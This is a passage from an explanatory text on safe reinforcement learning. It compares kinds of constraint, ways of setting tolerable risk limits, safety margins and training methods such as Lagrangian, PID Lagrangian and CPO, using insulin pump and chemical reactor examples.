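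With a limit of 60, this constraint rejects both B and C. It depends on how bad the bad nights are, so if C's bad nights rose to 480 minutes, its CVaR would rise to 96. But CVaR is still an average over fewer nights, and a limit of 100 would accept C. CVaR over the worst 1% of nights would be 400 for C, so the choice of the share of nights matters as much as the limit.

Estimating the tail is difficult because few runs fall in it. Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, assume that the total cost follows a bell curve, which lets them calculate CVaR from its mean and variance. They report good results on robots. But insulin costs like B's are far from a bell curve. B has a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of about 44, so the formula gives a CVaR of about 100, half the true figure. A policy could appear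 to meet a limit of 120 minutes while its worst nights averaged 200.

Some financial work limits the variance of the return instead. Wachi and colleagues connect this to the Sharpe ratio, which divides expected profit by its standard deviation. Variance measures how much results differ, so it is zero for A and would also be zero for a policy that caused 400 minutes of low glucose every night. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid-world experiments, a policy that headed for the dangerous states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal.

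### No exceptions

An almost-sure constraint on the total cost requires

P(Z ≤ d) = 1.

"Almost surely" means "with probability one", so in practice every night must stay within the limit. With d = 60, A passes but B and C fail. The constraint would also rule out a policy that reached 61 minutes once in a million nights. *Saute RL* (2022), which presents a method for training policies under such constraints, acknowledges that they can be too restrictive for some applications.

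A state-wise constraint applies to each step separately:

cₜ ≤ w at every step t

where w is the limit for a single step. A ban on low glucose sets w to zero. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a maximum dose in medicine and a maximum pressure in a chemical plant. As *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) observes, this is equivalent to limiting the largest cost in the whole run.

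A state-wise constraint doesn't limit how long a cost lasts unless the limit is zero. If the cost were the number of mg/dL below 70 and the limit were 5, a patient could spend all night at 66 without a violation. However, a small enough limit per step guarantees a limit on the total, and *MDPO* (2026) shows how small it must be when the total is discounted. For an undiscounted total of 10 minutes over 96 steps, the limit would be about 0.1 minutes per step, which would rule out any nonzero cost if the cost of each step is either 0 or 5 minutes.

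Surveys disagree about whether state-wise constraints are hard. Wachi and colleagues consider them easier to handle than cumulative ones, in theory and in practice. Kushwaha and colleagues call them significantly harder, and *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) places them among the most challenging constraints in the field. Both views are probably right, because state-wise constraints are easier to check but harder to satisfy. Checking one step requires only the cost at that step, whereas checking a total requires the history of the run. But one unlucky disturbance is enough to break a constraint that must hold at every step.

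Temporal-logic constraints express rules about order and conditions, such as "keep the catalyst valve closed unless the water valve is open". Software can translate such a rule into a small machine that tracks which conditions currently hold. Adding the machine's status to the state turns the rule into an ordinary constraint.

### How the forms relate

Wachi and colleagues prove that a limit on the total is a state-wise limit with a moving threshold. Let η be the remaining budget. It starts at d, and each step's cost reduces it:

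ηₜ₊₁ = ηₜ − cₜ.

Since costs are never negative, the total stays within d exactly when no step's cost exceeds the remaining budget. With discounting, the remaining budget is divided by γ after each step. An almost-sure limit on the total and a fixed limit on each step are therefore both special cases of an almost-sure state-wise constraint whose threshold can vary over time.

Suppose a patient's glucose may be low for at most 60 minutes and has already been low for 45. Only three more five-minute steps of low glucose are allowed, so the controller should dose more cautiously than it would at the same glucose reading with all 60 minutes left. It can do this only if its state includes the time left. *Saute RL* adds this kind of information to the state, and its experiments show that in some environments no policy can be optimal without it.

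The same argument turns a mean limit into a series of limits on the average cost at each step. Each limit depends on the average cost the policy has accumulated by then, so a designer can't write the limits down before knowing the policy. This makes this version more useful for proofs than for specifications.

The most useful relation for a designer lets an average stand in for a joint chance constraint. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in a run. A run with no unsafe steps adds nothing to the average of N, and a run with any adds at least one. The average is therefore at least as large as the share of runs that contain an unsafe step:

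P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

If a policy keeps the expected number of unsafe steps below δ, the probability of any unsafe step is also below δ. Wachi and colleagues derive this from Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. A designer who wants a chance constraint, which limits the probability of any unsafe step, can thus use the simpler methods for expected costs. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation because every policy that satisfies the substitute also satisfies the original constraint, but a policy can satisfy the original and fail the substitute.

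The loss can be large. On its bad nights, C has 400 minutes of low glucose, or 80 steps. It satisfies a 1% limit on nights with any low glucose, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.8, and the substitute allows only 0.01. To meet the substitute with bad nights of the same length, C could have only one in every 8,000 nights. The substitute is too strict by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in the runs that have any, which is 80 here.

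Chen and colleagues bound the reward that this costs. For a run of T + 1 steps, the best policy under the substitute earns at most

λδT / (T + 1)

less than the best policy under the true chance constraint. The multiplier λ is the price of the constraint, meaning the rate at which reward would rise if the designer loosened it slightly. Little is lost when safety is easy to achieve, because λ is then small. The bound also shrinks as δ approaches zero, although λ may rise at the same time. The proof assumes that the policy class is flexible enough to represent any behaviour.

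If entering an unsafe state ends the run, the number of unsafe steps, N, can only be 0 or 1, and its average is exactly the probability of failure, as Geibel and Wysotzki prove. A reactor runaway ends the run, so an undiscounted limit on the expected number of runaways is already a chance constraint. Low glucose can last for hours and come back, so N can be much larger than 1, and replacing a chance constraint with the same limit on N's average makes the insulin pump's constraint much stricter than the designer intended.

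### Discounting the cost

Many constrained methods discount the cost as they discount the reward, which gives

Z = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

Later harm then carries less weight in the constraint. Suppose B's 200 minutes of low glucose always come at the end of an eight-hour night. With γ = 0.99, they count as 94 minutes, and B's mean cost is 4.7 instead of 10. B could have such nights twice as often and still meet a limit of 10 on the mean cost. With γ = 0.9, the 200 minutes count as about eight seconds.

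Lowering the limit to match the discount fixes this only if harm is spread evenly over time. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) makes that assumption when it converts a permitted rate of dangerous steps into a discounted limit of roughly the rate divided by 1 − γ. For a mean of 10 minutes in an eight-hour night with γ = 0.99, the full version of its formula gives a limit of about 6.4. B, whose lows come late in the night, still passes at 4.7, and would pass even if its bad nights were a third more frequent. By those late hours, insulin from the evening has had time to act and the patient is asleep.

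Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much discounting weakens the substitution of an average for a chance constraint. Without a discount, their version guarantees that the probability of any unsafe step is at most δ. With one, the guarantee becomes δκ, where

κ = (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)γᵀ).

For a night of 96 steps and γ = 0.99, κ is about 1.7, so an intended limit of 1% becomes 1.7%. For γ = 0.9, κ is about 2,300, so the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Mestres and colleagues still found that discounting gave better results when they trained a humanoid robot and a drone. They restore the guarantee by dividing the permitted probability by κ, which makes the constraint more conservative.

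Chow and colleagues don't discount their chance constraints, because in many engineering problems a future threat matters as much as a present one. They discount their CVaR constraints because giving current costs more weight is often natural in finance and marketing. A designer can leave out the discount for a task that ends, such as a night of insulin dosing or a single reactor batch. If a process runs indefinitely, its undiscounted total cost could be infinite, but the designer can set the limit per day or per batch instead.

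### Matching the form to the failure

Wachi and colleagues advise choosing a constraint according to how much safety the problem requires, and note that the stricter almost-sure forms usually reduce reward. A designer can choose more specifically by considering the features of the failure.

A limit on mean harm suits harm that is frequent, mild, reversible and cumulative, such as brief, slight dips into low glucose or the ordinary price impact of selling shares. These events are common enough for a test to estimate their average well, but the estimate is poor for rare harm. For example, C has a 37% chance of showing no low glucose in 100 simulated nights.

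An irreversible failure that ends the run calls for a chance constraint. A runaway reactor is wrecked whether it exceeds the critical temperature by 5 degrees or 50, so it matters little that the constraint ignores the size of the excess. Kushwaha and colleagues list bankruptcy as the equivalent in finance.

CVaR is better than a chance constraint where severity varies widely. A trading loss can be an inconvenience or can close the firm, but a chance constraint treats all losses above its threshold alike. CVaR probably also suits long episodes of low blood sugar, because the danger to a sleeping patient grows as glucose falls further and stays low longer. A designer could combine a mean limit for the insulin pump's everyday lows with a CVaR limit for its worst nights, and apply both to each patient separately.

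When harm can happen quickly, state-wise limits, which apply at every step, are better suited than limits on a cumulative total, because the total may not reach its limit until the damage is done. The share seller needs a maximum order size, and the reactor needs a maximum temperature well below 365 K. State-wise limits still depend on what can be observed, so a temperature limit cannot prevent a build-up of unmeasured initiator.

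If the policy learns on the live system, it also matters whether the constraint holds during training. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, methods for state-wise limits typically aim to keep the process safe both during and after training. Methods for limits on the total are usually meant to ensure safety only after training, which is acceptable when the policy trains in a simulator but not when it trains on a patient.

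Even where a failure can kill, the strictest form of constraint may be impossible to satisfy. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that strict satisfaction at every step is impractical when random disturbances have no upper bound, and that existing methods satisfy constraints only on average or with high probability. No pump can guarantee that glucose never falls below 70, because the patient may exercise or skip a meal. If both low and high glucose are strictly banned, there may be no policy that satisfies both bans.

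When Kim and Oh's method finds no update that meets the limit, it ignores reward and reduces the CVaR as far as it can. This is a sensible fallback, but a designer who asked for zero risk would end up with a policy whose level of risk nobody chose.

Strict constraints can also be impossible to verify. No number of nights without a violation proves that the probability of one is zero, and 300 such nights in a row only make it unlikely that the true rate is above 1%. Even an ordinary expected-cost limit can't be checked exactly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an exact average would take infinitely many runs, so its experiments estimate the cost from a finite number.

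Both objections are much weaker when the constraint applies to the controller's own commands. A body or a chemical reaction can always do something unexpected, but software can guarantee that no dose, valve setting or order exceeds a maximum, and an engineer can check the code. So it makes sense to use "never" only in limits on commands, and to state limits on glucose, temperature and losses as averages, probabilities or CVaR. The pump's maximum dose has to depend on how much insulin is already active.

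## How strict to make the limit

Most training methods take the limit as an input, so someone has to decide what to allow and express that judgement in the controller's units. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call this limit the "allowed upper bound" on the cost.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) objects to any limit above zero where an unsafe state means real damage. It argues that a positive limit encodes an arbitrary idea of acceptable risk, and that the amount of violation a learner needs to make progress varies greatly between tasks. The objection is fair when researchers pick a limit because training works well with it, but weaker when they derive the limit from a tolerable rate of harm. A zero limit is also no use for a pump that cannot guarantee zero violations.

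### From a tolerable rate to a number

Suppose doctors and patients agree to tolerate one severe low per ten patient-years, where "severe" means that the patient needs someone else's help. A pump that decides every five minutes makes 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 decisions a year, so the allowed probability per decision is

1 / (10 × 105,120) ≈ 0.00000095,

or about 9.5 in ten million. That sounds negligible, but 10,000 users would still suffer about 1,000 severe lows a year, nearly three a day.

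The total of 1,000 depends only on the average rate across users. It would be the same if 1,000 users had one severe low every year and the other 9,000 had none. The figure per decision needs stronger assumptions, because it spreads the risk evenly over all decisions, although most of the danger probably comes from doses for meals and corrections. If five such doses a day carried all the risk, each could have a probability of about 55 in a million of causing a severe low, 58 times as much. The calculation also assigns all the allowed risk to the controller, leaving none for exercise, sensor faults or users' mistakes. Since a severe low usually develops over many decisions, a limit of one per 3,650 days is easier to train against, though checking any rate this low takes very many trials.

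For the reactor, the calculation can start from a limit on the risk of death. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risks, gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

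Suppose, with invented figures, that a runaway has a 1 in 10 chance of killing the most exposed neighbour and that the plant starts the reactor 50 times a year. The upper limit then allows one runaway in 1,000 years, or one in 50,000 start-ups. The fast start-up policy described earlier, which failed in one run in 50, would fail 1,000 times as often as the limit allows. The broadly acceptable level would allow only one runaway in five million start-ups.

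HSE treats the range between those two levels as tolerable only if the operator has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Constrained training doesn't do this by itself, because if more risk brings more reward, the best policy takes all the risk the limit allows. A designer who wants to follow HSE's approach therefore needs both a ceiling and a penalty on risk below it. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* notes how widely industry uses HSE's document, but HSE itself calls the figures guidelines and says that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers.

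### Where designers get their numbers

Physics and physiology provide the clearest thresholds, such as 365 K for the reactor and 54 mg/dL for the patient using the pump. These thresholds show roughly where serious harm begins, but not how often a controller may reach them. They can also differ between people. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) examined treatment records for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with drugs called vasopressors, and doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute are associated with more deaths. Doctors exceeded that threshold in 2.27% of their decisions. Some of those doses may have been mistakes, but the sickest patients tend to need the most drug, so a fixed cap could deny them the dose they need.

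The record of current controllers shows how much harm patients already face. Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, in *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis*, studied 13,922 young people with type 1 diabetes. Those whose pumps adjusted insulin automatically had 5.59 severe lows per 100 patient-years, against 6.63 for those whose pumps did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The limit in the example, one severe low per ten patient-years, is 10 per 100, so it would allow a new controller to cause almost twice as many severe lows as occur with the automatic pumps already in use. The automatic group also had more ketoacidosis, at 1.74 cases per 100 patient-years against 0.96, so a designer who looked only at the rate of lows would miss this hazard.

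Past rates of harm also differ between patient groups. *Effectiveness of the flash glucose monitoring system in preventing severe hypoglycemic episodes* reports 11.7 severe hypoglycemic episodes per 100 person-years among high-risk patients. *Glycemic Outcomes Persist for up to 2 Years in Very Young Children* reports a rate of 0.90 among children using an automated pump, although that rate is based on a single event. A limit based on the high-risk group would be far too loose for the children.

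Regulators' limits vary too. A table in Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* runs from 1 in 1,000 a year for the Canadian Dam Association to 1 in a million for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, though the entries don't all measure the same thing. The Netherlands is ten times stricter with new facilities than with existing ones. HSE explains a similar difference in its planning advice by saying that refusing new housing near a chemical plant costs much less than making existing housing safer. The same reasoning supports a stricter limit for a learned controller that isn't installed yet.

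If experts can't state a number, designers can ask them which of two runs is safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) explains why this can underestimate risk. Suppose an expert ranks three nights with 5, 20 and 400 minutes of low glucose. The ranking would be the same if the worst night had 25 minutes, but the average would be 17 minutes instead of 142. A cost model that learns only the ranking can therefore estimate an unsafe policy's average cost as below the limit. Li and colleagues also ask whether each run is safe, and train the model to score unsafe runs at least a set amount above zero. This gives bad runs more weight, but the designer has to choose that amount.

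### Inferring a limit from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer a limit from the behaviour of experts who respect it. The algorithm uses records of their actions and, usually, a known reward function. It searches for behaviour that would have produced more reward than the experts' did, and infers that they avoided it because of a constraint. Many methods then train a new policy under the inferred constraint, compare its behaviour with the experts' and repeat.

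In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) tested a method for learning a hidden boundary on simulated robots that had to keep their position above −3.0. The method fitted a model of the robot's movement to one expert run, then searched for the boundary that best explained why the run was optimal. They compared it with an earlier method, ICSDICE, which also received runs from imperfect policies.

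| Robot | True boundary | Zhang and colleagues' method | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −3.0 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt | −3.0 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

The estimate of −2.05 puts almost a full unit of safe ground off limits, while the estimate of −3.99 lets the robot go almost a full unit too far. The methods made these errors even though both were given the form of the constraint and had to estimate only one number.

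In a harder test, the learner had to find the shape of unsafe regions in four mazes. The researchers marked the 15% of each map with the highest predicted cost as unsafe, then scored its overlap with the true unsafe regions, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores averaged 0.71 for a second method by Zhang and colleagues and 0.43 for ICSDICE. Because the researchers chose the 15% cutoff, the scores show whether a method located the unsafe regions correctly, but not whether it would have set the right limit unaided.

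Better algorithms can't remove all of this uncertainty, because many limits fit the same demonstrations. If operators never take the reactor above 358 K, the limit could be 359 K or 365 K. There might also be no safety limit, if operators stayed below 358 K only because hotter batches made worse polymer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, which is why most methods assume the reward is known. That assumption is doubtful in medicine. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes cancer patients who share the same toxicity limits but differ in how much quality of life they would give up to live longer. A learner that assumed they all wanted the longest survival could mistake one patient's preference for a safety limit.

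Demonstrations also give little evidence about dangers that nobody had a reason to approach. According to *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), methods that infer constraints from demonstrations look for the smallest set that explains the experts' choices. If a dangerous action earns less reward than the experts' choice, the reward alone explains why they avoided it, so these methods infer no constraint against it. If the designer later changes the reward, that action may become attractive, and the learned constraints won't forbid it.

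*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can't use safe demonstrations to distinguish failure from the states in which failure has become inevitable. An expert driver avoids hitting a tree, but also avoids getting so close at such a speed that braking would be useless. The learner sees neither situation, so it infers a constraint that rules out both. That constraint is useful on the same car, because a controller must avoid the point of no return. But that point depends on the brakes. Likewise, a temperature limit inferred from a reactor with a clean cooling jacket would be too loose for one with a fouled jacket.

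Fang and colleagues inferred constraints from the sepsis records and trained a policy that gave no excessive doses and made no sudden changes. This made it stricter than the physicians it had learned from. The team evaluated the policy on past records, which can't show what would have happened to a patient who needed a high dose and did not get it.

### Safety margins

A controller's measurements and forecasts contain errors, and its equipment carries out commands imperfectly. The limit it enforces therefore has to be stricter than the true limit, by a margin that covers these errors.

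Take 365 K as the reactor's true limit, and suppose that the thermometer can be wrong by 1.5 K, the half-hour forecast by 4 K and the effect of the cooling jacket by 1.5 K. If all three errors can peak together, the margin is their sum, 7 K. If they are independent, they will rarely do so, and engineers often combine them as

√(1.5² + 4² + 1.5²) ≈ 4.5 K.

Suppose also that the temperature normally swings 5 K above its target, and that each extra kelvin raises production by 4%. All of these figures except the 365 K are invented.

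| | Enforced limit | Highest target | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 365 K | 360 K | 100% |
| Independent errors | 360.5 K | 355.5 K | 84% |
| Errors that peak together | 358 K | 353 K | 76% |

Assuming independence is risky here, because a fouled jacket would both weaken the cooling and make the forecast less accurate. If the errors are independent, a perfect thermometer would reduce the margin by only about 0.3 K, whereas halving the forecast error would reduce it by 1.6 K. The plant would therefore gain more from estimating the unmeasured initiator, or from making decisions more often, than from a better thermometer.

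Limits on average cost need a margin as well, because training estimates the average from limited data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) subtracts a margin from the limit when the policy must satisfy the limit strictly. Tightening a limit usually lowers reward. In *HASARD* (2025), a standard constrained method kept to each limit but earned less reward as the limit became tighter.

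For the insulin pump, a margin can also reduce safety. Innolitics (2022) reproduces a US rule that requires more than 85% of a glucose sensor's readings below 70 mg/dL to be within 15 mg/dL of the true value, with 95% confidence. The Dexcom G6 sensor achieved 88.5%, according to Innolitics, so about one in nine of its low readings was off by more than 15 mg/dL. If errors are similar at slightly higher readings, a controller that kept every reading above 85 mg/dL would still let some patients fall below 70. A wider margin would prevent more of these lows, but the patient would get less insulin, which raises the risk of high blood sugar.

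### When no policy meets every limit

Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one policy satisfies all the limits. Tightening the limits to add a safety margin leaves fewer such policies and can leave none. A failed training run doesn't prove that none exists, since the algorithm may have missed one. For a small problem with known probabilities, a solver can determine whether one exists.

The designer can then relax a limit. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calculates the smallest shift in the constraints that makes the problem solvable, showing which limits to loosen and by how much. However, the size of the shift is a mathematical distance that doesn't reflect which harm is worse, so an hour of dangerously low glucose may count the same as an hour of slightly high glucose. A doctor should review the result before anyone adopts it.

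Ranking the limits builds in that judgement. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simple procedure that starts with the most important constraint and adds the others in order until no policy satisfies them all. Another version has no thresholds and minimises the top-ranked risk as far as possible before considering anything else. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that this gives the lowest-risk policy, whereas a constraint with a non-zero limit may let the controller spend some time in an unsafe region to reach the goal sooner. Ranking without thresholds would be disastrous for the pump, because if avoiding low glucose came first, the best policy would give no insulin at all. Ranked limits need thresholds so that a lower-ranked harm still counts once the controller has made the higher-ranked one rare enough.

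If the limits that remain would allow intolerable harm, the designer should refuse to automate the task. HSE rules out activities whose risk exceeds its upper limit, whatever their benefits, unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. But refusing a learned controller rarely eliminates the risk. The patient still needs insulin, and the reactor will still run under a PI controller or a human operator, so the alternative has to pass the same test.

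### Who may decide

People disagree about who should set the tolerable rate. One view leaves it to experts who weigh costs against benefits but, as HSE points out, this calculation puts no upper bound on the risk to any one person. Another view gives everyone a right to a fixed level of protection, but regulators who follow it may plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend too much on them. HSE combines the two by capping the risk to each individual and weighing costs below that cap.

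In his 1986 report on the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", a line HSE quotes in its guidance on nuclear power. In practice, politicians and officials have often interpreted that opinion when setting limits. HSE's limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people is one in 5,000 years, based on a risk that ministers judged just tolerable for the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames.

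Public demand for safety doesn't always match the statistical risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure centres, although the historical risk of death was low. HSE considers it legitimate for the public to demand a higher standard of care from organisations that look after young people, even if someone who cares only about lives saved per pound could call the licences a mistake.

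Whoever bears the harm has the strongest claim to decide how strict the limit should be. An adult with diabetes gets both the benefit and the risk of a pump, and can reasonably accept more episodes of low blood sugar in return for better blood sugar control overall. But the manufacturer sets the default for all 10,000 users, some of them children, so a regulator needs to set a ceiling that individual patients can tighten. The reactor's neighbours likewise need a say in its limit. An institution selling its own shares can choose its own limit on losses, but if the money belongs to clients, it needs their agreement.

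## Training a policy to respect a constraint

Once a designer has chosen a constraint and a limit, a training algorithm has to find a policy that satisfies the constraint and still earns a high average total reward, J_R. Most such algorithms handle expected-cost constraints, which require J_C ≤ d, where J_C is the policy's average total cost and d is the limit.

### A fixed penalty

The simplest approach needs no new algorithm. The designer multiplies the cost by a fixed weight λ, subtracts it from the reward and trains as usual, so that the policy maximises

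J_R − λJ_C.

The limit does not appear in this formula. The designer can only pick a weight, train a policy and measure the cost that results.

Take three invented insulin policies and a limit of 10 minutes of low glucose a night:

| | Reward | Minutes low | Score with λ = 4.9 | Score with λ = 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 40 | 10 | −9 | −11 |
| Aggressive | 100 | 20 | 2 | −2 |

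Of the three policies, the moderate one is the best that meets the limit, but no weight selects it. The aggressive policy scores highest at any weight below 5 and the cautious one at any weight above 5, so a small increase past 5 cuts the cost from 20 minutes to none. Choosing at random between those two policies could give an average cost of 10 minutes, but at λ = 5 every mixture scores the same, so the weight does not determine the proportions.

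Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same thing for a one-line problem, minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit. With a weight below 1 the solution breaks the limit, and with a weight above 1 it sacrifices all the achievable performance. A designer can't easily check in advance whether a task has this shape, because doing so requires knowing the trade-off between reward and cost near the limit, which is what the designer is solving the constrained problem to find.

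Trained policies show similar jumps. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a safe area. With a weight of 1, the robot violated the constraint by a wide margin, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. A weight that works on one task may also fail on the next. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000, and the same selection rule picked 0.3 for one environment and 1 for another. Testing each weight can take a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven trials to find a weight that shrank a neural network to a target size.

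Another objection to penalties is that they make it hard to hold anyone to account. A regulator can check whether a system keeps to a limit of 10 minutes, and can see when someone raises that limit to 15. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes safety, but it can pass for routine tuning.

Penalties have defenders. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the cost so far to the state and penalise only runs that exceed the limit. They prove that a large enough weight then guarantees a chance constraint. The weight has to be at least the reward at stake divided by the product of the permitted probability and the limit, where the reward at stake is the gap between the best unconstrained policy and the best policy that never exceeds the limit. If those policies earn 100 and 40, and at most 1% of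 nights may exceed 60 minutes, the weight is

(100 − 40) / (0.01 × 60) = 100.

A designer who doesn't know the second figure can use the reward of any controller known to stay within the limit. The resulting weight is larger, so it is still sufficient. But the guarantee covers only the optimal policy for that weight, which training may not find, and a large weight can make the policy more cautious than necessary. In *ROSARL* (2023), for example, a penalty-only method had fewer violations than two constrained methods while exploring a simulated robot task, but struggled to combine high reward with avoiding unsafe states.

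### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training until the cost meets the limit. It starts from the expression

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ at least zero.

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, J_C − d is positive, and the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J_R. So the policy that does best against this opponent is the one with the highest reward among those that meet the limit.

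Training alternates between the two sides. With λ held fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so, as Kushwaha and colleagues show, improving L is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward at each step. The algorithm then measures the new policy's cost and updates the weight, now called the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)),

where α is a step size. Suppose the pump's policy averages 14 minutes of low glucose a night, the limit is 10, α is 0.05 and λ is currently 1. The multiplier rises by 0.05 × (14 − 10) = 0.2, to 1.2, and each minute of low glucose now costs the policy 20% more reward. If the average later falls to 7 minutes, the multiplier drops by 0.15. It can settle only where the cost equals the limit, or at zero if the policy meets the limit without any pressure.

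The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty per unit of violation, and notes that adding it to a standard training algorithm requires few code changes. The most common version, PPO-Lagrangian, adds it to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy while keeping each update small.

The designer still has to choose the step size α, but this is easier than choosing a penalty weight. In a classification task with a required average of 70%, Ramirez and colleagues found that the Lagrangian method reached the target with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, while no fixed penalty weight from the same set of values did. A poor step size makes training slow or unstable, but it doesn't change the problem being solved, as a poor penalty weight does.

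Proofs that the method works rely on conditions that are hard to check for a neural network. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) proves that the last policy in training approaches the best one that meets every limit. The proof assumes that a saddle point exists, where neither the policy nor the opponent can do better by changing alone, and that training cannot stall far from the best policy. The paper also adds a term that pulls the multiplier towards zero, which steadies training but introduces a bias. With that term, the opponent's best multiplier is above zero only if the cost exceeds the limit, so a designer who keeps the term large should expect a small violation.

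When the limit d is zero, the multiplier can never decrease, because costs are never negative and so J_C − d can't be negative either. *SB-TRPO* points out that the result then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. A starting value that is too low permits unsafe behaviour, and one that is too high makes the policy permanently overcautious.

### Oscillation and the PID correction

Even with a sensible limit, the cost tends to swing above and below it during training. The multiplier is in effect a running total of past violations, so it keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, and the penalty is harshest just as the cost gets back down to the limit. That pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier then shrinks for as long as the cost stays low, and by the time the cost returns to the limit, the penalty is too weak to keep it from rising further.

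Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar fault in control engineering. A controller that acts only on the sum of past errors responds late. The usual remedy is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which also acts on the present error and its rate of change. Their multiplier is

λ = max(0, K_P × present excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost),

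where the excess is J_C − d and the three K values are weights. The sum of past excesses also stays at or above zero.

In the pump example, the multiplier of 1.2 corresponds to a K_I of 0.05 and a sum of 24. If K_P and K_D are both 0.1 and the cost has just risen from 12 minutes to 14, the multiplier becomes 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.8, so the penalty responds more strongly to the violation than it does under the plain method, where the multiplier is 1.2. If the next measurement is 8 minutes, the sum falls to 22 and the multiplier to −0.2 + 1.1 = 0.9, compared with 1.1 under the plain method, so the penalty also eases off sooner.

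Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried with the plain method. Adding the proportional term removed most of this while keeping reward high. A larger α also suppressed the swings, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes in response to noise and lowered the reward. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, but this has so far been tested only in simulation. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most of the algorithms compared on one set of robot tasks still struggled to find a consistently safe policy because they oscillated near the limit.

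### CPO, step by step

The Lagrangian method aims for a policy that meets the limit at the end of training. CPO, the 2017 algorithm by Achiam and colleagues, aims to keep every policy along the way close to the limit or below it. It calculates a new multiplier from scratch at each update, as follows:

1. The algorithm runs the current policy and records the rewards and costs. From these it estimates how small changes to the neural network would alter J_R and J_C.
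2. It considers only policies inside a trust region, whose action probabilities differ from the current policy's by at most δ on average. (This δ is a distance, unrelated to the permitted probability in a chance constraint.) The records come from the current policy, so predictions about very different policies would be unreliable.
3. It approximates the cost by a straight line. If the pump's policy averages 9 minutes of low glucose and the limit is 10, the algorithm may pick any change in the trust region that it predicts will add at most one minute.
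4. It picks the permitted change with the highest predicted reward. It then checks the proposed policy against the recorded data and shortens the step until the estimated cost is within the limit.
5. If the approximation leaves no permitted change, because the current policy is too far over the limit, the algorithm takes a recovery step. It ignores reward and moves in the direction that reduces cost fastest.

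Achiam and colleagues create a safety margin by adding to the cost function a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. In their tests on simulated robots, this margin almost cancelled out the approximation errors.

They also prove a bound on how far one update can overshoot. If the algorithm solves the update exactly, the new policy's discounted cost satisfies

J_C ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)².

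Here γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest difference in expected cost, over all states, between following the old policy throughout and taking one action from the new policy before following the old one.

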